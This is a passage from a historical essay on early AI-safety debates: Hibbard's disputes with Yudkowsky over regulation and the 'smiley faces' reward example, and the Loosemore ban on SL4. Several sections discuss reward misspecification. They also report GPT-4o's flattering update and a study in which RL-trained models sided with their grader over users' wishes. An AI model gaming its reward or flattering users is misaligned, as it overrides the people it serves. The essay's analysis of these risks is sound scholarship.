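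This is the most direct evidence, and it is four years closer to the events than the essays. But he was asked only whether the criticism had made his mistake worse, and he did not say whether it later helped him correct it. His remark about his parents also raises the possibility that poor objections can do harm by giving someone practice at defending an error. In 2008 he wrote that people instinctively preserve positions they have argued for publicly, and he had argued for his mistaken position on the Extropians list.

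If the objection had no effect, the correction depended on Yudkowsky's perfectionism, his sense of obligation to Atkins and a story he happened to be writing. A group cannot count on such luck. It needs other people who can act on an objection the founder rejects, as Bostrom did when he kept human-friendly values in the FAQ. Atkins's role is a small point in favour of institutions, because Yudkowsky could tell Bostrom that they simply disagreed but felt he owed something to the man paying for the work.

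The evidence best fits a mixture of these readings. Yudkowsky probably adopted some of Bostrom's ideas in early 1999, since the precautions closely followed Bostrom's proposals. We cannot tell from the record whether his main change of mind came from remembering Bostrom's argument, half remembering it or thinking of the same thing himself. More than one person could have discovered the problem, and Yudkowsky may have discussed it in private.

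When a founder does not record which objections changed his mind, critics cannot tell whether objecting again is worth the effort. Newcomers who read only the essays of 2008 would learn that Yudkowsky had made a serious mistake and found it by himself. They would have good reason to admire his honesty, but they might also conclude that he did not need others to correct him.

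## A critic who was partly right: Hibbard and the Singularity Institute, 2003–2006

Bill Hibbard's objections to the institute are easier to follow than Bostrom's, because Hibbard kept copies of the argument on his university web page and said when he changed his mind. In May 2003 he wrote to SL4 that the institute was ignoring politics and had not defined the key words in its plan. In 2006 he and Yudkowsky argued about whether a machine rewarded for human happiness would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard was right about much of the politics, but Yudkowsky saw a flaw in Hibbard's plan for safe AI that Hibbard had missed.

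Yudkowsky now ran the list, which he had not done when he argued with Bostrom, and Hibbard was criticising the plan on which Yudkowsky's institute was based.

### The critique of May 2003

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard made four criticisms of *Creating Friendly AI* and the institute's shorter guidelines. He posted the critique to SL4 and to a list about AGI.

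Hibbard's main complaint was about politics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress made would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought the researchers' intentions would matter little. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop machine, and the dangerous ones to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. Corporations would build AIs to seek profit, and governments to seek political and military power. If an independent researcher made the crucial discovery, a large organisation would read about it, buy it or seize it. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force through regulation, and an agency to enforce it.

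Hibbard also objected that the guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving any rigorous standard for them. A company could define them to suit itself and claim to be following the guidelines.

A related problem was that only a superintelligence could apply the institute's definition of friendliness. The AI would have to know most humans well enough to separate what everyone shares from what varies between people, and then work out an unselfish morality from the result. Hibbard asked what values would guide the AI while it was still learning to do this, and as far as he could tell, the programmers would choose them.

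His last criticism was that Yudkowsky modeled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which Hibbard considered important but not sufficient. He thought intelligence rested on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The hard part is the credit assignment problem. For example, a chess player who wins after 40 moves has to work out which of them helped. Hibbard believed that brains had evolved reasoning, and a mental model of the world, to solve this problem.

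### Yudkowsky's six assumptions

Yudkowsky replied the next day that he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, so the main risk was that someone would do it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that someone who understood that much would use the knowledge for something "small and mean". He said that people who lacked this knowledge and fought over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

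This argument depends heavily on a guess about character. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that technical skill and generosity go together, and Hibbard had already said that history shows the opposite. Yudkowsky's assurance that he was not for sale gave no reason to trust anyone else's project.

He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

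| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", and intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will obtain the essential ones |
| No AI improves itself rapidly, and everyone's AI advances at about the same rate | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how AIs would evolve |
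| Giving an AI a morality is easy | He had never said so |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | They regulate nuclear power, and AI will certainly be unsafe if nobody regulates it |
| Officials can identify features of an AI that matter enough for the public to vote on | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

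Yudkowsky misread Hibbard on some of these points. He also answered the criticism of Bayesian reasoning as though Hibbard had proposed a non-Bayesian kind, and compared that to a perpetual motion machine, when Hibbard had said only that Bayesian reasoning was not enough. But Yudkowsky's guess about rapid self-improvement was fairly close, since Hibbard wrote two weeks later that he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity.

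Yudkowsky conceded almost all of Hibbard's criticism of the undefined terms. He called his theory "confessedly incomplete", agreed that it was alarming not to have the full specification, and said he was working on it. He also agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he would keep a young AI away from the real world and, if it had to act, let it do what the programmer said. Hibbard had objected to this reliance on programmers.

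The institute's later plan, "collective volition", dealt with part of the criticism. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that this removed the dependence on undefined words, but he still thought the plan discounted politics and did not say what would motivate the AI while it developed. By June 2006, Yudkowsky could think of hardly any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct. Hibbard had been right that the earlier plan was inadequate, but nothing in the exchange shows that Yudkowsky replaced it because of him.

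### Takeoff and regulation

On 23 May 2003 Goertzel suggested that the speed of takeoff was the key to the dispute. In a soft takeoff, government regulation and careful peer review might help, and he thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards of this kind. Much of what the institute recommended was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

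Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hibbard depended on how quickly AI would improve. Yudkowsky had said that if AIs could not improve themselves rapidly, he might write the subject off "as ordinary politics". Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if the Singularity happened before governments could react. But even with a slow takeoff, the institute's plan would still have lacked the missing definitions, and Hibbard would still have had to show that his values for AI were safe.

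Hibbard saw three choices: prohibit AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible because it would mean stopping technological progress worldwide. He did not want regulation to begin immediately, since it would only get in the way while nobody was close to real intelligence.

Yudkowsky routinely challenged people who called for regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce it, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said nobody ever had. Hibbard posted a draft on 29 May, admitting that he had no experience of regulation and that experts would need to refine it. The draft required any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value.

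To enforce this, Hibbard suggested making powerful chips stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate. The government could restrict the most powerful chips to inspected computing centres and run its own project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A less strict version would license private projects, with inspectors working inside the design teams. Treaties would prohibit military use of large learning machines and set up inspection bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also listed events that could disrupt the scheme, such as Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2s.

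Yudkowsky criticized the happiness rule. In the parts of his answer that Hibbard quoted, he wrote that an AI could satisfy it with drugs, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked and sounded happy. He warned that the AI would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. He also argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

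This was a serious objection to the happiness rule, but the chip controls and inspections did not depend on that rule. A government could have used them to enforce a different rule or to stop large projects. Hibbard had made it easy to confuse the rule with the means of enforcing it by putting his preferred AI design into the text of the law.

Some members rejected public control on other grounds. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map, and told Hibbard that his faith in them was "touching". She posted this more than a week before Yudkowsky's remarks about Congress and gave her own reasons, so her post is poor evidence of deference. Members who distrusted governments may simply have liked the institute's approach. Hibbard thought the contempt for ordinary people resembled that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

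### The smiley faces

The example soon changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed, in a computer graphics journal, building relatively simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was co-editing, and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

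Yudkowsky's argument used a story about the US Army. Researchers supposedly trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It did well on their own photographs but failed the army's tests, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky later said he had never found an original source for the story and that it might not be true.

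Hibbard complained in June 2006 that he had never proposed using such a network. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a smiley face would not fool it. He also said Yudkowsky was criticising an old idea. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that kept learning from people's agreement about who was human and who was happy.

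Yudkowsky explained that he had chosen Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and most of those who made the same mistake had done so in conversation or on mailing lists. He thought it unfair to hold an email written in half an hour to the standard of a journal article. This was considerate to the members of SL4, but it made Hibbard the example because he had published his idea properly.

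Yudkowsky's best reply came a week later. He agreed that a superintelligence could notice the difference between a smiley face and a smiling person. But training examples do not settle whether it would put them in different categories for the purpose of reward.

A very small case shows why. A black-and-white image with two pixels has four possible versions, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort these into "smile" and "not a smile". If a trainer labels three of them, two of the 16 rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth image. With n possible images and k labels, the number of rules left is

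2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 256-by-256-pixel pictures, n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so no realistic number of labels would narrow the choice much. The learner has to rely on its own bias toward some rules over others. If its training never included a molecular smiley face, the trainer can't assume that the learner will classify one as a person would.

Hibbard answered that people face the same difficulty and still agree about most categories, including "human". He said a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them too if it were rewarded for agreement. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a machine might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count them as human agreement.

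### Recognising and wanting

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were confusing whether an AI can recognise what people mean by happiness with whether it is motivated to bring that about.

Hibbard's view was that Yudkowsky's AI had to be clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to know a person from a drawing. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. But in the 2001 design, the simple machine's judgment becomes the source of reward, and the superintelligence does not get to correct it. Let R be the reward for an outcome, and let H be the superintelligence's own estimate of how happy people would be. Suppose it compares two futures:

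- a thriving human civilisation, with R = 10 and H = 10
- a galaxy of smiley faces, with R = 100 and H = 0

The numbers are invented, but an AI that maximises R will choose the smiley faces while correctly estimating that nobody is happy. Making it more intelligent improves its estimate of H but doesn't change R. Hibbard had already stated the principle he needed here in May 2003, when he wrote that "values and intelligence are independent".

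Some of the confusion was Yudkowsky's fault. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against inferring what an AI would do from what it could do without asking about its motives. He called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after someone who concludes that a superintelligence will bake city-sized cheesecakes because it could. Yet in the smiley passage he asked how a network would classify a picture, so Hibbard had good reason to reply about classification.

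Robin Lee Powell, a less prominent member, put the point more clearly, objecting that Hibbard's AI could just leave people's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard said nobody would recognise this as long-term satisfaction with life, and asked why the AI would do something that Powell could see people did not want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell replied. Hibbard answered that the AI would take what people say into account, because it is part of how they express their emotions. This answer works only if the AI's reward follows people's considered wishes, which was the point in dispute.

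Yudkowsky separated the questions better in 2008. In *Magical Categories*, he imagined that Hibbard had given an AI a perfect concept of a human smile. The AI would please its programmers while it was weak. Once it was powerful, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying the faces. The AI understands what a smile is, but smiles are the wrong thing to maximise.

Readers attributed one comment on the post to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. The commenter combined both positions, arguing that a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions, so it would not confuse smiley faces with happy people by accident. But the commenter added that it might still turn the world into smiley faces if that was its goal.

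### The footnote

Yudkowsky had promised in his first reply that, whatever else happened, he would add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response, and he did. The footnote, in MIRI's online copy of the chapter, summarises Hibbard's objection, links to both men's replies, and states that the 2004 proposal had replaced the 2001 one. Yudkowsky had also asked list members for outside opinions about what would be fair, and he thanked Hibbard in the August 2006 draft.

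Hibbard had wanted more than a footnote. He had clearly accepted the criticism and repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he said he was not sure it would inevitably fail. He asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused because he saw no relevant difference between the proposals and thought the old paragraph was easier for outsiders to follow. The footnote gave careful readers a way to check, but it was harder to remember than the joke about smiley faces, and the chapter was meant to be the institute's new standard introduction to Friendly AI.

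Two decades later, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) still introduced Hibbard's work through the smiley faces, though it also gave Hibbard's objection to them. This illustrates idea authority, because Yudkowsky's example outlasted the proposal it was meant to criticise and drew attention away from what Hibbard had said about politics.

The 2008 post also linked to Hibbard's reply, but its tone was harsher. Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard illustrated the lack of any professional test for people who talk about AI morality. One commenter told him that the belittling tone was bad for debate. Another defended him, saying that little got past Yudkowsky and suggesting that he was provoking readers on purpose to study their reactions, as Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees. This looks like real deference, because the commenter assumed that the founder had a good reason and then invented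 one. But another reader called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples Yudkowsky could have chosen, while agreeing with his general point.

Hibbard continued to engage with the institute after the dispute. He held a public dialogue with its director in 2012. The title page of Hibbard (2014), *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, lists MIRI as one of his affiliations, and in the book he credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about badly instructed AI. By then Hibbard was working on how to stop an AI from corrupting the source of its own rewards. He proposed having people at one time evaluate outcomes at another, so that an AI would gain nothing by changing people to make them easier to please. Yudkowsky and Powell had pressed him on a similar problem.

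### How the claims have fared

Hibbard was right about who would own the largest systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues (2025), estimates that companies' share of the computing power of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, cost about $7 billion, close to Hibbard's figure of $5 billion. In 2005 he also doubted that the institute could build true AI before well-funded competitors such as Google and Microsoft. He did not foresee that new organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the leaders, but they needed billions of dollars from large companies to get there.

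Hibbard was only partly right about the values companies would choose. They do not simply instruct their models to maximise profit, and several publish rules for how their models should behave. But the companies write those rules themselves, which is the arrangement he objected to.

On regulation, the institute has moved much closer to Hibbard's position. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track the chips, verify how people use them and ban some kinds of research. Hibbard's 2003 draft also had a computing threshold, chip controls and international inspection.

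However, Hibbard wanted governments to supervise the building of safe AI and thought prohibition was impossible, while MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence because it thinks nobody knows how to make it safe. MIRI's plan is also compatible with Yudkowsky's old doubt that officials could judge an AI's morality by inspecting its design, since an inspector can count chips without judging the AI's values. Hibbard was right that specific, enforceable rules were possible, but MIRI appears to have reached its position through different reasoning.

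His numbers are now out of date, so a law with fixed limits would have needed constant revision. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second might mark the boundary of greater-than-human intelligence, but a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can perform about that many. He considered chips capable of 10¹² powerful enough for home use, and a PlayStation 5 is about ten times as fast.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Today's language models learn much of what they know by predicting text, which is not what Hibbard meant by reinforcement. They have also shown that he was wrong in 2003 to think a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of them. But after this text training, developers use reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful and better at reasoning. In one common method, people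 compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This resembles Hibbard's 2001 plan, except that it rewards approval instead of happiness. Yudkowsky's statement that reinforcement learning "is not the true Way" was a poor guide to how people would build powerful AI.

It was a better guide to the dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), is a more direct test. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its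 grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader.

The models in this experiment had information about what both sides wanted, and training changed whose wishes they followed. This supports Yudkowsky's and Powell's view that recognising people's wishes is not enough. The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning always has this effect, or that a model would go to extremes to please its grader.

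### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

Hibbard's claim that advanced machines would recognise what people mean has held up well, and this led to a dispute about MIRI's own record. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued roughly as follows:

1. MIRI's earlier writings treated it as very hard to specify a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can.
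2. GPT-4 can make such judgments when someone asks it to, and it usually understands instructions in the way people intend them.
3. So this part of the problem has turned out to be easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should revise its views.

Barnett argued that people now had something close to the function they needed, before superintelligence arrived. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values.

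Yudkowsky replied that getting a concept into an AI's model of the world is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. People were still discussing Barnett's post in January 2025.

The older texts partly support each of them. Yudkowsky's example of the permanently smiling faces dates from 2008, so he drew the distinction before seeing GPT-4. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser likewise accepted that a dangerous superintelligence would be able to learn human values, but added that "capability does not imply motivation".

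But MIRI also made the claim that Barnett attributed to it. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky called the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good" that no set of training data could fully specify. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that he could not describe in conversation what he meant by learning and satisfying human values, and that building Friendly AI seemed to require solving "huge swaths of philosophy" first. Language models now give sensible answers to many questions about human values, although the philosophy remains unsettled. Hibbard had predicted something like this in the same dialogue. He compared values to language, where programs that learned statistically from people's usage had done better than rules written by linguists.

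MIRI should therefore lower its estimate of how hard it is to convey ordinary human values, but its argument about motivation still stands. The case for lowering the estimate is also incomplete, because a model that judges familiar cases well may judge badly when a much more capable system searches for strange outcomes that the model will rate highly. The smiley faces were meant to be an example of such an outcome.

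Heylighen goes further than Barnett. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any values does not apply to them. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that further training can change which wishes a model acts on, out of those it understands.

### Sorting a critic's claims

Hibbard presented his politics, his theory of intelligence and his design for safe AI together, which made it hard for others to accept only some of his ideas. Yudkowsky dismissed the politics as the product of a mistaken model of AI. By 2012 Hibbard had separated the politics from the technical questions. He told Muehlhauser that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of "its wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. Muehlhauser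 agreed that this was a very hard problem and was not sure whether the technical one was harder.

It is reasonable to trust a critic somewhat less after he makes a mistake. Suppose half of all critics are reliable and right about 80% of their claims, while the other half are right about 40%. Before hearing anything from a new critic, a reader should expect any one of his claims to be right 60% of the time. If the first claim turns out to be wrong, the chance that he is one of the reliable critics falls from 50% to

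0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%

and the chance that his next claim is right falls from 60% to 50%. That is a reason to check the next claim carefully, not to ignore it. The drop should be smaller still when the two claims call for different knowledge, as Hibbard's views on machine learning and on the behaviour of corporations did.

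## Moderation, bans and departures

Hibbard could still post on SL4 after three years of arguing with Yudkowsky. However, Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore from the list in August 2006, after an argument about a psychology experiment. Loosemore had been objecting to the institute's ideas since 2005.

Critics can disappear from a forum without being banned. A moderator can delete a critic's message but let him keep posting, and later readers may find only other people's complaints about the deletion. Other members can be so hostile that he posts less or gives up. He may also leave voluntarily because he is bored, busy or unconvinced. An archive usually shows a ban, but when someone stops posting, it is often impossible to tell whether he lost interest or was tired of being insulted.

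### The rules

In June 1999 an argument about guns was causing trouble on the Extropians list. More announced that Greg Burch, who was more active there than he was, would issue a ruling and could suspend anyone who ignored it. The announcement favoured neither side. Yudkowsky, then an ordinary member, replied "Hear, hear!" and wanted the ruling to set a precedent. He thought that as the list attracted more people, it would stay interesting only if someone enforced a limit on repetitive argument about fundamentals. He was happy for members to explain the basics to novices, but not to argue about them. A moderator enforcing such a limit could easily mistake someone with a good objection to the basics for someone who hadn't understood them.

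That September the members discussed Crocker's Rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker. Under these rules, as Yudkowsky explained them, nobody may object to a message because it is blunt, politically incorrect or personally insulting, but members may still say that it doesn't belong on the list. Yudkowsky thought that objection would remain necessary until lists had "collaborative filtering", in which readers' ratings decide what other readers see.

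Crocker's Rules let a critic attack a founder's ideas without worrying about manners. But they also let the founder be rude, and he may have the power to decide what belongs on the list.

SL4's posting rules were stricter than anything on the Extropians list. Newcomers were told to read the list for a week before posting, check their spelling and grammar, and avoid one-line replies. About 200 people read the list in September 2002, so a writer who spent a minute to save each reader two seconds would save readers more than six minutes in total. If someone raised a topic that members had already discussed or that posters should already know, moderators could refer them to the archives or another list. Anyone unsure whether humans had evolved or arrived by flying saucer could expect to be barred from posting again after their first post.

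The rules called this approach "sniper-based moderation", a name taken from a member's complaint that a moderator should act like a sheepdog herding stray members back, not a sniper picking them off. The name was at least honest, and the policy was milder than the charter of Yudkowsky's restricted list of 1999, which excluded all debate about the Singularity itself. But the rules let the moderator decide what posters should already know, and SL4's moderator had written much of that material.

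### The Linda problem

The argument with Loosemore began in May 2006, when members were discussing how to judge the forecasts of futurists such as Kurzweil. Yudkowsky posted part of a chapter on cognitive biases that he had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that also contained his smiley-face example. It described a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then had to choose the likelier of two descriptions:

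1. She works as a bank teller and is an active feminist.
2. She works as a bank teller.

Of 142 students, 85% chose the first. This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. It matters for forecasting because each detail added to a story about the future makes the story less probable but may make it more convincing.

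Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, argued that the students might have been answering a different question. In ordinary conversation, the second option would suggest that Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Suppose 50 women fit Linda's description and work as bank tellers, and 40 of them are active feminists. Read literally, the second option covers all 50 women and the first covers only 40, so the students were wrong. On Loosemore's reading, the second option covers only the other ten, so the students were right.

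He suggested that a careful questioner would have added that Linda might or might not be a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had already tried something very close to this in 1983, when they changed the second option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. 57% of students still made the mistake, so the ambiguity may account for only about a third of the original errors.

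Yudkowsky's chapter also described an experiment that Loosemore's reading could not explain. One group of students estimated the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher figures. Neither group saw the other's question, so the contrast between the questions could not have affected how the students interpreted them.

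Loosemore recognised the difficulty and offered a different explanation. The first group might never have thought of earthquakes, while the second might have assumed that an earthquake would cause a flood and estimated only the chance of an earthquake. This is a plausible account of the students' thinking, but it explains their mistake rather than showing that they didn't make one, because a person who forgets that earthquakes can cause floods will underestimate the chance of a flood.

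Loosemore wrote that he was only showing that another explanation was possible, and that somebody might already have done the experiment to test it. He was less cautious about the implications for AI. He thought human judgment used mechanisms more powerful than calculating probabilities, and that researchers who saw people as badly designed probability calculators might blind themselves to evidence about how intelligence works. Yudkowsky was the obvious example, though Loosemore did not name him here.

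### "Read the literature"

Yudkowsky replied that researchers had refuted this explanation long ago. He told Loosemore to read two standard collections of papers, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* and *Heuristics and Biases*, before making up his own interpretations. Loosemore objected that he had not made them up. He said he had discussed such questions at length with Mike Oaksford, a psychologist of reasoning he had known at two universities, and less often with Oaksford's collaborator Nick Chater. He also listed other researchers who he thought would sympathise with him.

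On 25 August, Yudkowsky answered at length. His best evidence came from Loosemore's own account of trying another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the player bets on a sequence of colours appearing in a series of rolls. Two of the choices are

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so whenever the second appears, the first does too. But the second has a larger share of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and most people choose it. Loosemore reported that he had chosen it too, because he was in a hurry and noticed the proportions of the colours but not the difference in length. He offered this sarcastically, as a case in which psychologists would call him stupid when there was a better explanation.

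Yudkowsky pointed out that this was already the psychologists' explanation. They say that people judge how typical something looks when they should be judging how probable it is, a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. Loosemore could have learned this from any introduction to the subject. He had accused the field of treating such shortcuts as mere mistakes, but Yudkowsky added that the field regards them as often useful and that one school of researchers emphasises the evolutionary reasons for them.

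Yudkowsky then drew a conclusion his evidence didn't support. He looked up two of the researchers Loosemore had mentioned, Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had no idea the field existed. But Loosemore had also mentioned Barbara Mellers, who in 2001 had worked with Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, on experiments about the Linda problem. Yudkowsky ended by repeating his original advice as "RTFM!", a programmer's rude way of telling someone to read the manual.

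The next day Loosemore began reposting his old messages to the list as a series, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006). Part nine repeated his original argument about Linda, almost unchanged except for a new title. It did not mention the "whether or not" experiment or anything else in the books Yudkowsky had recommended.

### The ban

Loosemore says he offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could suggest, and to accept the expert's opinion. He says Yudkowsky banned him shortly afterwards and later told members to stop discussing the matter.

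Yudkowsky's reason, as he later explained on LessWrong, was that Loosemore had falsely presented himself as an experienced cognitive scientist with a thorough knowledge of the conjunction fallacy. Loosemore did have a background in cognitive science, with publications on dyslexia and neural networks, among other subjects, but his messages show that he did not know the research on the conjunction fallacy well. A person can overestimate his knowledge of a neighbouring field without lying, and Yudkowsky had written on 25 August that he would not accuse Loosemore of bluffing, because Loosemore did not know enough to realise what he was missing.

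Yudkowsky was mostly right about the experiments. He later defended research on the conjunction fallacy in two blog posts, arguing that it had become one of the best replicated biases because so many people had questioned it. But the subject was not completely closed. In 2016 linguists were still developing explanations that resemble Loosemore's, and *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) places one of Yudkowsky's posts alongside the long dispute between Kahneman and Tversky and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

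The dispute about AI is harder to settle. Loosemore complained in 2012 that the institute assumed future systems would run on a "utility function", an explicit rule that scores possible outcomes. He expected other mechanisms to replace it, and today's leading language models do not contain such a rule. He also thought the alternative might be very stable and therefore safe, but a mechanism is not stable just because it is different. Yudkowsky won the argument about how students had answered the Linda puzzle, which concerned a bank teller, but that did not settle either question about AI.

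Loosemore was sarcastic, suggested that his opponents could not cope with evidence against their worldview, and repeated his argument instead of addressing the replies. Yudkowsky was insulting too, but he was also running the list. He decided that Loosemore was dishonest, removed him and, by Loosemore's account, ended the discussion in which members might have disagreed. One commenter, looking back, thought that neither man had behaved well but that neither had done anything to deserve a ban. He also thought that a person on one side of a dispute is biased and should not be the one to impose a ban.

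Some forums now have rules for moderators' conflicts of interest. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) moderate the EA Forum, where people sometimes criticise CEA. The forum's policy is that an outside moderator should preferably handle any case involving CEA, and that moderators should generally lean against taking moderation action over criticism of CEA. The head moderator, who works for CEA, admits in the policy that she can still influence or veto decisions. A similar rule on SL4 would have let someone else decide Loosemore's case, perhaps with the same result.

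The same commenter thought it obnoxious to ask for an outside adjudicator when losing a scientific argument. But Kahneman and Hertwig had done much the same thing when they designed experiments together, with Mellers as the arbiter. The experiments gave both of them new evidence but did not end their disagreement.

### The argument in 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. Loosemore commented that the criticism did not go far enough. He called the institute "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed" and said that its supporters had spent six years using the ban to discredit him.

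He had recently had such an argument with Muehlhauser, the institute's director. Loosemore had written on Facebook that LessWrong had sent all his comments on one thread to the trash within 24 hours of Yudkowsky taking an interest in it. Muehlhauser called this "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and compared it to the messages that had led to the ban. Readers had voted the comments down, and the site hid comments with scores below −3 until someone clicked on them, but nobody had deleted them. Loosemore answered that if all the members of Congress shouted whenever one of them stood up to speak, many people would call that censorship.

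Muehlhauser was right about the facts, though most readers would never see the comment. His use of the ban was less fair. He linked to the announcement, so readers could check it, but he treated Loosemore's dishonesty as established when only Loosemore's opponent had ruled on it. A founder's ban can become part of a critic's reputation in this way, and people who trust the founder may see no need to read the original argument. Yudkowsky later encouraged this when he called Loosemore an idiot and warned LessWrong readers to think carefully before spending much time arguing with him.

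Several other commenters in 2012 thought the ban was an overreaction. One who had been on SL4 thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the punishment was disproportionate, because another member had stayed on the list despite misunderstanding arguments about Gödel's theorem for years. A second commenter read the old thread and concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but was either somewhat dishonest or very imprecise. A third argued that Yudkowsky had been much more hostile to Loosemore than to his other critics, so the episode was a poor basis for calling the community a cult. Loosemore replied that the episode had followed a long series of derogatory remarks, and that the attacks had continued ever since.

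Someone asked how Karnofsky's criticism could have received so many upvotes if the community suppressed dissent. Loosemore answered that Karnofsky influenced large donations and the institute wanted the money. This might explain why the staff were polite, but many of the site's users had no connection with the institute, and some opposed giving it money. It also doesn't explain why Hibbard and Goertzel, who had criticised the institute for years and had no large sums to offer, still held public dialogues with Muehlhauser that same year. Loosemore had good grounds to complain about how he was treated, but much weaker grounds for his claim about how everyone else was treated.

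A ban can also affect people who were not involved. A member who had seen many of the emails recalled that SL4 went quiet for months, probably because most participants were disgusted, and that many moved to a new list started by Goertzel. Goertzel has said he started his lists on AGI and the Singularity in 2004, so they would not have been new in 2006, though people could still have moved to them then. Overcoming Bias also opened that November, which gave members another reason to spend less time on SL4.

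### Deletion and banning on LessWrong

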